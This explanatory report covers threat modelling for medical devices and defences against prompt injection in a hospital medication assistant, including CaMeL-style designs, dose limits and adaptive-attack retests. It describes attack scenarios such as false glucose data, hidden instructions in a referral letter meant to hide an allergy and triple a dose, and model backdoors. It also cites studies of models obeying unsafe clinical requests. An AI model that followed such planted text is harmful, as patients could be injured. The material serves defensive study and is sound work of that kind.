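A developer has to know how an attack could reach the patient before deciding where a fixed rule belongs and which cases should go to a person. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a product, by what routes and with what effect, and which controls address each route. The *Playbook for Threat Modeling Medical Devices* (2021), written with FDA funding by the non-profit research organisation MITRE and the medical device consortium MDIC, organises the work around four questions: what is the team building, how could it fail or be attacked, how will the team respond to each threat, and was the analysis good enough?

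The playbook does not prescribe one method. Systems-theoretic security analysis, or STPA-Sec, suits products with many connected parts, because it treats an accident as a loss of control and not only as the breakdown of a part. Every component may work as designed, and the patient may still come to harm if one of them acts on false information. The analyst takes five steps:

1. List the losses nobody will accept, such as a patient's death.
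2. List the hazards that could lead to those losses.
3. List the control actions the system can take, such as giving a drug.
4. Work out when each action would be unsafe.
5. Set constraints that prevent those situations.

### An insulin app as a control loop

*Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (Mitra, Hallajiyan et al., 2025) applied the method to d-Nav, a phone app that uses machine learning to recommend insulin doses. d-Nav is not generative, since its output is a dose.

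The analyst begins by drawing the loop. A glucose meter measures the patient's blood sugar and sends the reading over the home Wi-Fi to a cloud service, which passes it to the dose model running on the phone or on a server. The app shows the recommended dose, and the patient injects it or a pump delivers it. Blood sugar falls, and the meter measures it again.

As the drawing shows, the app's maker controls little of the loop. Other companies make the meter, the router, the phone and the cloud service, and the patient puts them together at home. An attacker can therefore make the model recommend a wrong dose by changing the data it receives, without tampering with the model itself. Mitra and colleagues call this false data injection.

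Next, the analyst records the technology behind each connection, such as the wireless protocol, operating system and firmware, and searches public databases for known flaws. For d-Nav, the team found possible weaknesses in five places: a compatible meter, the meter's link to its cloud service, that service's link to the dose model, the phone's link to the model, and the phone's Android software.

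The analyst then traces how a flaw could lead to an injury. The team chose dangerously low blood sugar as the hazard and excess insulin as the unsafe control action. In their scenario, an attacker gets into the home network through an unpatched router and alters the readings on their way to the cloud, so the model recommends too much insulin.

A simplified calculator shows how serious this could be. Suppose it recommends enough insulin to bring the reported level $G_{\text{reported}}$ down to a target. The patient's real level then ends up at about

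$$G_{\text{after}} = G_{\text{true}} - (G_{\text{reported}} - G_{\text{target}})$$

If the true glucose level and the target are both 120 mg/dL and the attacker reports 200, the patient ends up at 40. Doctors consider anything below 54 serious, and a low level is more dangerous at night, when the patient may sleep through the warning signs. d-Nav works from a history of readings, so one false value might do less harm. Mitra and colleagues did not work out how many false values it would take.

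They also left the choice of defences to future work. The playbook's four options are to eliminate a threat, mitigate it, accept it or transfer it to someone else. The maker could eliminate this route by having patients type in their readings, though this would introduce typing errors. It could mitigate the threat with a meter that digitally signs each reading, so the app can reject altered ones.

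A dose limit also helps if it covers cumulative changes as well as single steps. Even with a cap of 20% per change, like UpDoc's default, an attacker who kept supplying high readings could double the dose in four steps, because $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$. The clinician's absolute maximum dose would have to prevent that.

The maker could transfer the risk by telling patients to update their routers. MITRE and MDIC advise considering whether the other party can do what it is asked, and many patients could not update a router. If the maker accepts a risk, its reasons should satisfy outsiders with different priorities, such as hospitals and patients.

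### How well the method works

Mitra and colleagues examined 15 devices by hand and judged 11 vulnerable to false data, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death. They compared published attacks on similar models with known flaws in connected equipment. This shows that an attack route may exist, but the team did not attack the devices. The method also lists attacks whether or not an existing safety margin would stop them, so the maker must remove those it has already addressed.

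The analysis covers false data entering the model but not unauthorized commands sent to the insulin pump. The same team's survey of recalls includes one over a security flaw in remote controllers for insulin pumps, with more than 90,000 users. An attacker who can command the pump directly does not need to fool the model, and a dose limit inside the app would not stop them.

The successor tool, *SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026), automates the search for flaws and attack routes. It extracts the technologies from a device's documents, looks up the ten newest database records for each, and uses language models to identify which ones could let false data in and then describe how an attack might proceed. The paper tests it on d-Nav and four other FDA-cleared products, which measure bone density, detect diabetic eye disease, assess embryos, and read pulse and breathing from video.

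SAMD found all 30 technologies that the documents named. It retrieved 165 records and flagged 57 as relevant, of which the researchers confirmed 36, a precision of 63.2%. They also checked 22 of the 108 records it had rejected and found no mistakes. This is only modest reassurance, because if five of the 108 were relevant, a random sample of 22 would miss all five about 31% of the time.

The reported accuracy of the attack scenarios is 95.3%, but this is the average of five device scores, and one device had only a single scenario. Overall, about 32 of the 36 scenarios (89%) were correct. All the errors concerned the eye-disease product, which had the most confirmed flaws. Two other language models judged the scenarios. They could assess whether a scenario was consistent with the documents, but not whether it would work on a real device.

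The choice of the ten newest records is a larger weakness. Of the 36 confirmed flaws, 35 dated from 2025, but hospitals keep equipment for many years. Mitra and colleagues noted that the camera used with the eye-disease product came with a computer running Windows 7, which Microsoft stopped supporting in 2020. A search limited to recent records could miss the old flaws that matter most on such a machine.

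SAMD also used only public documents, which often omit details such as firmware. A manufacturer could supply these details, but even a complete search finds only flaws that someone has already reported. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results.

### What a generative model adds

Suppose the insulin app gained a language model that talks to the patient, reads letters from the clinic and can change the pump's settings. Everything in the original threat model would still apply, but it would need new entries.

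| Part of the loop | Threat to the original app | Added threat in the generative version |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's input | False glucose readings | False statements or planted instructions in the conversation |
| Outside documents | None, if the app reads only measurements | Instructions or false facts in a clinic letter |
| Model | Wrong dose from false readings | Backdoor in the foundation model; replacement by the supplier without notice |
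| Memory | False values in the glucose history | A false statement that the app stores and reuses in later conversations |
| Control action | Wrong dose | Any harmful advice, or a harmful change to the pump |

The third step of the analysis, listing the control actions, is much harder for a language model. A dose calculator has one kind of output, but a language model could advise a patient to skip a meal, stop taking a tablet or ignore a symptom. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned that a long exchange can drift from giving information to directing action, and it is assessing risk across realistic conversations. An analyst would have to do the same, because each reply may look harmless on its own.

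The developer can shorten the list of threats by limiting what the model can do. If the model can only explain a dose from a separate calculator, it cannot change the pump. It can still give bad advice, so the analyst must keep that threat in the table.

False information is also harder to recognise. Software can reject a glucose reading of 2,000 as out of range, but a range check can't catch a false claim in a letter that a doctor doubled the patient's insulin last week. The app would have to check the claim against the prescription record.

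Searching vulnerability databases is also less useful for generative products. A typical record describes a flaw in a particular version of a product, which its maker can patch. Obeying planted text is a weakness of language models in general, so finding no record for the chosen model is little evidence that it is safe. SAMD's search categories include communication protocols, operating systems, and external libraries and data sources, but not system instructions or stored conversations. An analyst would have to add those by hand.

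### Decisions that need a security specialist

Hallajiyan and colleagues think device makers can handle the first three steps of STPA-Sec themselves, since these depend on knowing the product and its clinical use. The last two require security expertise, which they describe as limited among developers of medical machine learning. They don't measure this, but public FDA device summaries give it some support. In more than 65% of the summaries that Mitra and colleagues examined, manufacturers either gave no information on how they had assessed security or used a method the team considered inadequate. Some companies may have done security work that they left out of their summaries, and the older summaries raise the figure, since none before 2014 mentioned a security assessment.

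If a specialist joins only at the fourth step, others will already have made some of the most important choices. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Medical Device and Health IT Joint Security Plan* (2024), a voluntary guide from an industry body that advises the US government, calls for a knowledgeable security professional during project planning. One reason is that a project that ignores security during planning may later lack the money and people for it.

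The specialist's main decisions in a generative product would be these:

| Decision | When | What the specialist helps settle |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Before anyone writes code | Which outside data may reach the model, which tools it may call, and where the fixed checks go |
| Supplier | Before the contract | Whether the supplier will keep a model version fixed, announce changes and allow security testing |
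| Data handling | Before training or document retrieval begins | Which sources the product may use, and who may add to them |
| Update channel | During design, then at each update | Who signs an update, which tests it must pass, and how to return to the old version |
| Release | Criteria during planning, decision at the end | Whether the remaining risks meet the criteria |

Supplier choice probably needs the most improvement. The council expanded that part of its plan after an industry benchmarking report found that supplier management was a weak point. A company that rents a foundation model depends on its supplier even more than a company that buys an ordinary component.

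The plan also matches the amount of security work to the size of a change. A new product gets all the recommended activities, while a routine maintenance update may skip some if the company documents why. A new version of a foundation model should count as a major update because it can change every answer the product gives, though it could easily be mistaken for maintenance since the product's own code stays the same.

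### Authority to stop a release

In the council's example organisation, a chief product security officer advises senior managers and the heads of research and manufacturing. The job description does not mention stopping a release. A manager under pressure to launch could listen to the advice and go ahead anyway.

An unlimited veto could also harm patients by delaying a product that would help them, and blocking an update may be riskier than releasing it if the update repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. A security specialist may not be able to judge these clinical harms.

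MITRE and MDIC describe a compromise called the quality gate, a minimum standard that software must meet before release. A project manager may approve a minor exception, but more serious ones need approval from increasingly senior people. The council similarly wants companies to define acceptable risk at the start, in a plan that business leaders, developers, quality staff and qualified security staff review and approve.

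Release of a safety-critical generative product should be blocked by default. If the product fails a criterion, the security specialist should be able to stop the release, and only an executive who is also responsible for patient safety should be able to overrule that decision, in writing. A risk score should not be the sole criterion because, as MITRE and MDIC warn, people can manipulate the scoring to get below the threshold. The same authority should cover updates and switching off features after release, since a supplier may deliver a new model when no launch is planned.

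### A security engineer, a central group or outside testers

A security engineer inside the product team knows the design and is present when the team makes everyday decisions, such as giving the model access to another database. But the engineer can get used to the team's assumptions, and may report to the manager whose deadline would slip if a security problem came up.

A central group can review several products, compare them and keep a shared catalogue of threats. Its independence also makes it a better judge of whether to stop a release. But when MITRE and MDIC interviewed device companies, they found that many with central groups had only a handful of experts, too few to write every threat model for a large company. A group that small may see a product only near the end of development, when changing the architecture is expensive.

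Outside testers have no attachment to the design and may try attacks that the company has not considered. But they need time to learn the product and usually need something finished to test. Passing their tests shows only that the product withstood the attacks they tried with the time and documents they had. The dispute between Mindgard and Doctronic shows that outsiders may also be unable to access the version in use.

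Several of the companies that MITRE and MDIC interviewed combined these arrangements, placing central experts in product teams and training the teams to do more of the work themselves. For a generative medical product, it is probably best if the embedded engineer maintains the threat model, the central group reviews it and decides whether the product can be released, and outside testers attack the product before launch and after major changes. However, the interviews were mostly with large manufacturers such as Medtronic and Roche, and a company with 20 employees cannot copy this structure.

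### The problem for small firms

According to an infographic for the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Joint Security Plan*, many device makers have fewer than 50 employees, and smaller ones struggle to find security talent. The plan acknowledges that adding security to a company's processes takes considerable time and money. If the requirements are too expensive, small firms may abandon useful products and leave the market to large companies, whose products are not necessarily safer.

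Generative products make the shortage worse because they require knowledge of AI, security and clinical practice, and few people have all three. A security engineer can see that someone could alter a glucose reading, a machine-learning engineer can estimate how much that would change the dose, and a clinician knows which patients that dose would injure. Companies often keep these people apart. Mondaq's *AI In MedTech Is Not Just Another Software Project* describes separate product, regulatory, quality, legal and security teams that may each do excellent work without anyone connecting it.

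One reply is that a company does not need one person with all three skills. MITRE and MDIC call threat modelling a "team sport", and a small firm could bring together its engineers, a practising clinician and a hired security consultant for a few days at the design stage. The consultant would need time to understand the product, though less for a small one. The firm would still need someone to keep the threat model current after the consultant left.

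Automation is a weaker answer. Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate that analysing the eye-disease product by hand would take 5.5 hours, compared with about three minutes with SAMD. But that is less than a working day, so this analysis cannot be what makes security unaffordable. The expensive part is having someone who can recognise that 21 of the 57 flagged records are false alarms, notice what the search left out and choose the controls. Without that person, automation would give a firm a longer list of problems but wouldn't help it decide which to fix.

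Free guidance helps with the planning. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) described work on secure design for AI devices that would involve engineering, security, regulatory and clinical teams. Its *Q2 2026 Report* (2026) lists new guides to third-party AI risk and AI governance, and lists a secure-by-design guide and a starter kit for workforce apprenticeships as due later in the year. Apprenticeships address the shortage of specialists, but they take years to produce experienced ones.

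Hospitals face the same shortage when they buy these products. Goh and colleagues recommend that hospital security staff run backdoor tests, that clinical governance committees run reasoning tests, and that both groups repeat attack tests while the product is in use. Nobody has yet validated their proposed framework in practice, and a small hospital may have no one able to run a backdoor test. A maker that skips this work because it is small therefore cannot assume that the customer will do it.

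The most practical way for a small firm to save money is to build a product that needs less defending. An insulin app has a much shorter threat model if it reads no outside documents, keeps no conversation history and cannot change the pump's settings. The firm gives up features, but it no longer has to pay specialists to study, test and monitor the attack routes those features create for as long as the product is in use. If the product is useless without those features, securing them is part of the cost of making it, and a firm that cannot pay that cost should not release the product to patients.

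## Designing a medication assistant that stays safe when its model is fooled

A small firm may be able to keep outside documents out of an insulin app, but a hospital's medication assistant needs them. When a patient arrives from another hospital, the referral letter may be the only record of what they were taking. The developer therefore has to assume that a planted instruction will one day reach the model and that the model will follow it. The rest of the product has to keep the patient safe when that happens.

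### Can developers eliminate prompt injection?

David C thinks it very possible that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection the way they did SQL injection. He warns against relying on filters that block known phrases, and against any product whose seller claims it stops the attack. He also passes on a rule that while a model processes a party's text, it should have only that party's privileges. An assistant reading a clinic's letter could then do no more in the hospital's systems than the clinic could.

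Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them at Microsoft, write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that rules enforced outside the model "provably eliminate" indirect prompt injection, as long as the data has the right labels and the rules are correct. This doesn't contradict David C, because he is asking whether an attacker can fool a model, while they are asking whether a fooled model can take a harmful action, such as sending out confidential data. They agree with him that training a model to resist attacks, or filtering its input, guarantees nothing.

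The proof covers the actions an assistant takes through its tools but not what the doctor reads on the screen, which can also injure a patient.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that a general-purpose agent (a model that plans and acts through tools) can be reliably safe while it runs on current language models. They think an agent built for one application can be, if its developers restrict what it can do. A medication assistant is a good candidate for this approach because its job is narrow.

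### How CaMeL works

The best-known restricted design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. It builds on the programmer Simon Willison's April 2023 proposal to split the work between one model that has tools and another that reads untrusted text. CaMeL treats the language model as an untrusted component and does not rely on models to regulate their own behavior. Schneier, in *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, called it an important advance.

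In the medication assistant, the design would work in four steps:

1. The planning model receives the doctor's request and nothing from outside. It writes a short program, for example to fetch the patient's allergies and weight, extract the current medicines from the referral letter, calculate a dose and save a draft order.
2. A second model, the quarantined one, reads the letter. It has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable, a sealed container that the planning model can pass to the next step but cannot read.
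3. Ordinary software labels every piece of data with its origin and updates the labels whenever the program combines data.
4. Before each action, the software compares the labels with a fixed rule. If the rule forbids the action, the software blocks it or asks the doctor.

Kolluri and colleagues give the general mathematics for designs of this type. In the simplest version there are two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. If the software computes a new value $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the label of $z$ is

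$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y, \qquad T \sqcup T = T, \quad T \sqcup U = U$$

so one untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted. A tool call goes ahead only if the decision to make it, and each input that matters, has a label the rule accepts.

Suppose the software saves a draft order only if both the decision and the dose are trusted. If the program multiplies the hospital guideline's dose per kilogram by the weight in the hospital's own record, the dose is trusted because both numbers are, and the order goes through. If the weight came from the referral letter, the dose is untrusted, and the software stops the order even if the number is correct.

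Labels can also protect privacy by listing who may read each document. A text that draws on two documents may go only to people on both lists. If the doctor, the pharmacist and the referring clinic may read the letter, but only the doctor and the pharmacist may read a psychiatric note, the software would block a summary of both from going to the clinic.

Developers have to decide how many values their labels can take. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares eight systems that use labels and observes that two-value labels are easy to reason about but lose any ranking between sources. With only two values, a letter from a partner hospital would count the same as a file that an anonymous visitor uploaded.

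The guarantee assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy. A doctor's stolen login defeats it, and so does a backdoor in the foundation model if the trigger can reach the planner. The separation still helps against some backdoors, because an attacker who can only write letters cannot get a trigger to a planning model that never receives them.

### The cost in completed tasks

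Researchers measure these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers have tampered with emails, files and web pages. According to the summary in *Why Trust Your Agent?* (Kearns, 2026), CaMeL solved most of the tasks with provable security but lost some usefulness. Kolluri and colleagues report that CaMeL and FIDES, a similar Microsoft design, lose up to 30% of task completion.

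Some of that loss is inherent. CaMeL fixes its plan before reading outside data, so it fails when the right next step depends on what a document contains. A doctor could ask it to extract the medicines from a letter, but not to carry out the follow-up the letter recommends. FIDES lets the planning model open a sealed variable, but then treats the model's later actions as untrusted.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that the usual comparison exaggerates the rest of the loss, because it scores an unprotected agent as if it never needed human approval. Real products do require approval for some actions. GitHub Copilot Chat, a programming assistant, runs read-only tools by itself but asks the user before using others. The team therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks that each agent finished without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, a plain agent that had to ask before every consequential action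 finished 24.3%. Adding labels and rules raised this to 35.5%, and FIDES reached 50.1%.

The team's own design, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1%. Its planning model receives the rules and labels in advance, so it can search for a plan that the rules allow. It can also prompt the user to vouch for a whole document once, so if an email lists ten tasks, the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions.

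A hospital should be careful with this feature, because a doctor who vouches for a referral letter also vouches for any text in it that is too small or faint to notice. It would be safer to ask the doctor to confirm one extracted fact at a time, such as a drug and its dose, shown next to the line of the letter it came from. But that takes more clicks, and Kolluri and colleagues warn that people who face frequent approval requests begin to approve them without thinking. Their finding that no attack succeeded on AgentDojo also assumes that a person stops every malicious action the software refers to them. The trial with 225 physicians gives reason to doubt that assumption.

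In a second benchmark, WASP, attackers plant text in simulated Reddit and GitLab pages. They hijacked the plain agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the site and the model, but never hijacked PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks. But the tasks were to post a comment or vote for a post, which an agent can do without reading the planted text, whereas a medication assistant has to use what the letter contains.

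PRUDENTIA's results come from benchmarks, and the commercial agents the team names still rely on asking the user. Kearns notes that researchers have rarely evaluated such designs in clinical applications.

### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe CaMeL as one of six patterns that share a principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

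| Pattern | Restriction on the model | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Chooses from a fixed list of actions and gets no results back | Cause a wrong choice from the list |
| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before reading outside data | Change the content of a planned action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
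| Dual model | The model with tools never reads untrusted text | Falsify what the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Writes a full program in advance, and quarantined models process the outside text | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's words before the model writes its answer | Influence the search or summary made before the deletion |

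The right-hand column matters more in a hospital than in an office, because a manipulated medicine list can be fatal, whereas a manipulated email body is embarrassing. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend combining patterns. The assistant could use the CaMeL pattern for orders and map-reduce when a patient arrives with several letters, so that an instruction planted in one letter cannot affect how the model reads the others.

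"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" presents ten case studies, two of them medical. One is a chatbot that answers questions about drugs from the official leaflets. In the safer version, the model only finds the relevant passages and the software displays them word for word, so the chatbot cannot invent advice. A user could still manipulate the search so that it skips a warning.

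The second chatbot takes a patient's description of symptoms, consults a database or a doctor, and explains the diagnosis. In the strictest version, the model records the symptoms in fixed fields with no free text. According to the paper, this leaves no room for prompt injection in the summary. A checkbox cannot hold a command, but planted text or a lying patient could still lead the model to tick the wrong box, and the doctor would then diagnose from a false list.

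### A planted instruction in a referral letter

Suppose a patient arrives with pneumonia and a genuine referral letter, to which an attacker has added hidden text. The letter mentions a severe penicillin allergy that is missing from the hospital's record. The attacker wants to delete a medicine from the patient's list, triple the antibiotic dose, and hide the allergy.

The doctor asks for an antibiotic order, and the planning model writes its program without access to the letter. The quarantined model then reads the letter and, in the worst case, follows every instruction hidden in it.

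The deletion fails first, because the quarantined model has no tools and the program contains no step that edits the medicine list. Even if the model writes out a command, the software stores it as text in a variable, and a field that accepts only drug names would reject it.

The rule for saving orders blocks the tripled dose. Ordinary code calculates the dose from the hospital's guideline and the recorded weight, and does not use the attacker's number. If the developer had carelessly let the letter supply the dose, the rule would still have blocked the order because the letter is labeled untrusted.

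The third aim can succeed. The quarantined model leaves the allergy field empty, which is a valid answer. The code finds no allergy in the hospital's record and lets a penicillin through. Every part of the program has followed its rules. The doctor then reads a fluent summary of the letter, with no mention of the allergy. In the study by Hauke and colleagues, physicians flagged almost none of the omissions.

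A summary can also mislead by what it includes. Eyal Klang, a co-author of the study described in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, warned that a model can repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care. Most of these designs do not treat showing text to a doctor as a consequential action, so no rule applies to it.

Two changes would reduce the risk. The software could treat an empty allergy field from an outside letter as "unknown" and require the doctor to ask the patient before prescribing a penicillin. Ordinary code could also search the letter for drug names and words such as "allergy" and "reaction", and display those lines next to the draft regardless of what the summary contains. This search would miss misspelled words and text in poor scans, but instructions aimed at the language model would not affect it.

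None of this helps if the attacker wrote the whole letter, because they could leave out the allergy without hiding any text. Hospitals faced this risk before they had language models, and they usually handle it by confirming important facts with the patient or the sender.

### Evidence from a medical report generator

Kearns tested a similar redesign on a working application that writes hospital reports, including reports on Covid-19 patients, using invented patient records. In the original version, one agent had every tool, and the software assembled its instructions on the user's computer, where a user could alter them. The new version divided the work among four agents, each limited to the tools on its list, and assembled the instructions on the server. A detector also screened requests for signs of injection. Kearns ran 500 attacks on the two versions with five small commercial models.

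| Attack | Original | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Planted text in retrieved X-ray records | 31% | 10% |
| Planted text in the patient's clinical notes | 42% | 25% |
| Altered requests from the user's computer | 59% | Route removed |

The averages hide how much the redesign's effect depended on the attacker's goal. When the attacker wanted something outside the report, such as patient data or the use of another tool, the attack success rate fell from 21.7% to 2.5%. In six of the seven tool-misuse attacks that the redesign stopped, the attacker still fooled the model into attempting the forbidden call, but the software's tool limits blocked it.

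Attacks that planted text in the clinical notes to change the diagnosis succeeded 76.7% of the time before the redesign and 73.3% after it. Of the 35 attacks that still worked against the new version, 32 changed the reported Covid-19 result. The most persistent ones were worded as instructions from a clinical authority. The agent that writes the report has to use the notes, so an attacker who only wants to change the report needs no extra powers.

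The success rate of the same kind of attack through X-ray records fell from 48% to 20%. Kearns suggests this was because the report writer received those records only as another agent's structured output, whereas it received the notes as free text. The logs were not detailed enough to confirm this.

The redesign also raised the share of accurate reports from 72.5% to 86.5%, though each report took 5 to 72 seconds longer. The added security did not make the assistant less useful here, but the original system was easy to improve on. Kearns wrote the attacks, built the defences and scored the results alone, ran each attack once per model, and did not test attackers who adapt to the finished design. Most of the security gain cannot be credited to any one control. The detector accounted for at most 6 of the 43 attacks that the redesign newly stopped, and the tool lists for another 6.

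Kearns proposes, but has not tested, a remedy for the altered diagnoses. A separate image classifier already calculates the probability of Covid-19 from the X-ray. Ordinary code could insert that number after the language model has finished the report, so the model could not change it. The code could also flag any sentence that contradicts the number. The medication assistant could handle laboratory results and doses in the same way. This method would not work for facts that exist only in free text, such as the allergy in the letter, because there is no separate measurement to insert.

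### Limits, logs and a safe way to stop

The last line of protection is a set of controls that work the same way whatever the model produces.

Dose limits matter most for the patient's safety, and they should be set for each patient. Suppose the normal dose of a drug is 1 mg per kilogram and the product has the same 150 mg limit for everyone. A patient who weighs 50 kg could receive three times the right dose without setting off the check. A limit of 1.2 mg per kilogram would stop any dose above 60 mg for that patient. The weight has to come from the hospital's record, and a sudden change in it should be questioned. If a value the check needs is missing, such as a recent kidney test result, the dose should fail the check rather than pass on the assumption that the value is normal.

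Contraindication checks work the same way, comparing the finished order with the patient's recorded pregnancy status, allergies and other medicines. The tables behind these checks become a target for attackers, so no one should be able to edit them alone.

A rate limit caps the number of requests or actions in a given time. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of reusable controls for AI agents, applies rate limits to both incoming requests and outgoing calls. Rate limits make trial and error harder for an attacker. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and five attempts would have a 10% chance. A rate limit does nothing against a letter that works the first time, and it must never stop a doctor from ordering by hand in an emergency.

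David C recommends logging enough to recognise an attack, possibly including the model's full input and output and every tool call. Attackers usually have to refine their method, so a run of failed tool calls may be an early sign of an attack. These logs contain a lot of patient data and need as much protection as the medical record. The labels already track which documents contributed to each draft. If the log records this too, the hospital can find every order that drew on a letter it later discovers to be malicious.

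The developer also has to decide what the assistant does when something goes wrong. For a product that drafts orders, the safe state is to save no partial draft, tell the doctor that it has stopped, and leave the normal ordering screen available. Treatment that is already running continues, because stopping a blood thinner or an insulin infusion could be as dangerous as a wrong order. The response should be as narrow as possible. If one letter looks suspicious, the assistant can set it aside and work from the hospital's record. A circuit breaker, another control in the catalogue, stops sending requests to a service that is failing. The hospital could use one to switch every ward to manual ordering if blocked actions suddenly became common, but this works only if staff still know how to order without the assistant.

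Rollback means returning to an earlier working version. The assistant's behaviour depends on the model, the system instructions, the tool lists and the guideline documents together, so the hospital needs to restore all of them to a combination it has tested. The update system should still refuse old versions with known flaws. Restoring the software does not cancel orders that doctors have already signed, so someone has to use the log to find those orders and check the patients.

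### Reminders in the prompt

Developers can also add a sentence to the system instructions that tells the model to be careful. This takes almost no effort, and there is evidence that it helps. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on unsafe requests, such as skipping a patient's follow-up blood tests to save work. Some requests added pressure, such as an order from a superior or a claim that colleagues had already complied. Each model chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe.

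| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | Harmful choices with a reminder |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Invented scenarios | 10.6% | 7.2% |
| Scenarios based on real discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% |

The study appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. Market Business News reports that 19 of the 20 models improved and that the 10 million answers came from only 601 cases, which the team repeated under many conditions. When the researchers asked a model the same question ten times, all ten answers fell into the same category in 80.4% of cases, so a single safe answer does little to show that a model is reliably safe.

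The reminder may have worked better in this test than it would on a ward. It told the model to verify or escalate if a choice conflicted with patient safety, and the safe options in the test were actions of that kind. A model drafting an order would not have those options listed for it. The social pressure also mattered less than the study's framing suggests. Without a reminder, the models made harmful choices in 14.3% of cases with no added pressure and in 16.0% when a superior gave the order, so most of the harm came from the unsafe request itself.

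The experiment tested whether models obeyed open requests. It did not include hidden text or an attacker who knew about the reminder. In an earlier study, the same group put one invented medical term in each question. A one-line caution cut the models' errors "nearly in half", according to The Independent's 2025 article *AI chatbots ‘highly vulnerable’ to repeating false medical information, experts warn*. Clusmann and colleagues tested four models against instructions planted in cancer images, and a reminder to behave ethically helped only one of them.

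A stricter prompt-level measure is to replace the user's words altogether. *A Call to Action for a Secure-by-Design Generative AI Paradigm* (Alharthi and Kawaminami Garcia, 2025) presents PromptShield, a tool that matches each request to a template written by experts and rejects anything that does not fit. On 493 events from cloud-computing logs, GPT-4o sorted malicious events from legitimate ones with about 94% precision and recall despite an injection. But the test used only one fixed injection, and the template also explained how to classify the events, which would have improved the results even without an attack. In the medication assistant, PromptShield would screen the doctor's request but not the referral letter.

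Developers should include a safety reminder but not loosen any other control because of it. Even with a reminder, the models chose the harmful action in about a quarter of the cases based on real notes. The reminder's effect can also change with the model. The researchers advise repeating the safety tests after each model update, according to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*. A dose limit in ordinary code stays the same when the supplier replaces the model.

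## Twelve defences retested: what an attack test can show

The attacker could not adapt to the defence in either the PromptShield test or Kearns's test of a report generator. A low attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, may therefore mean that a defence is strong or only that the attacks were weak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences, most of which had shown attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence, changing tactics until something worked. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

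AI red teaming is the general name for such authorised attempts to make an AI model or product misbehave through its inputs.

### Four kinds of defence

Some of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, in which the user wants forbidden output. The others target prompt injection.

| Kind of defence | Idea behind it | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra wording in the prompt stresses the intended task | Over 95% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching; 98% against RPO |
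| Training | The developer trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% against Circuit Breakers and StruQ; 96% against MetaSecAlign |
| Filtering | A separate classifier screens the model's input or output | Over 90% against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor; 71% against PIGuard |
| Secret knowledge | The software runs a hidden check that attackers supposedly do not know about | Over 80% against Data Sentinel; 95% against MELON |

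The earlier figures for three of these defences come from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office and banking tasks on which researchers also measured CaMeL. The attacks supplied with AgentDojo succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. Those attacks are a fixed list and are not adapted to the defence being tested.

The rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues generally tested each defence on its original benchmark. Against StruQ, the attack only had to make the model print a specified phrase. For Data Sentinel, the figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's chosen task, which was about as high as with no defence.

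Training on known attacks failed because a model learns to resist the examples it has seen, and attackers then use others. Researchers had already seen this problem with image classifiers. Many of the successful attack texts looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless documents. This would be worse in a hospital, where genuine referral letters are full of instructions, such as to stop a tablet before surgery. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

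The study deliberately did not measure how hard each defence was to break. It gave the attackers plenty of computing power, on the principle that a defence offers no real security if a day of rented computing can break it. The effort required still matters for casual attackers, since most people who would like to tamper with a letter will probably not spend a day on it. But once one attacker finds a text that works, others can reuse or buy it without repeating the search.

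Unlike CaMeL, none of the 12 defences limits what a fooled model can do. Their failure is evidence against relying on the model to resist manipulation or on a detector to detect it, but not against designs that assume the model will be fooled.

### What human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. On a selected set of scenarios, the participants collectively succeeded in all of them, the automated search in 69%, and the fixed attacks in none.

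The participants had only limited information about the defences, yet they produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. Without the number of attempts, these counts show that the defences can fail but not how often. The 100% figure does not describe a typical tester, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of several hundred people broke it.

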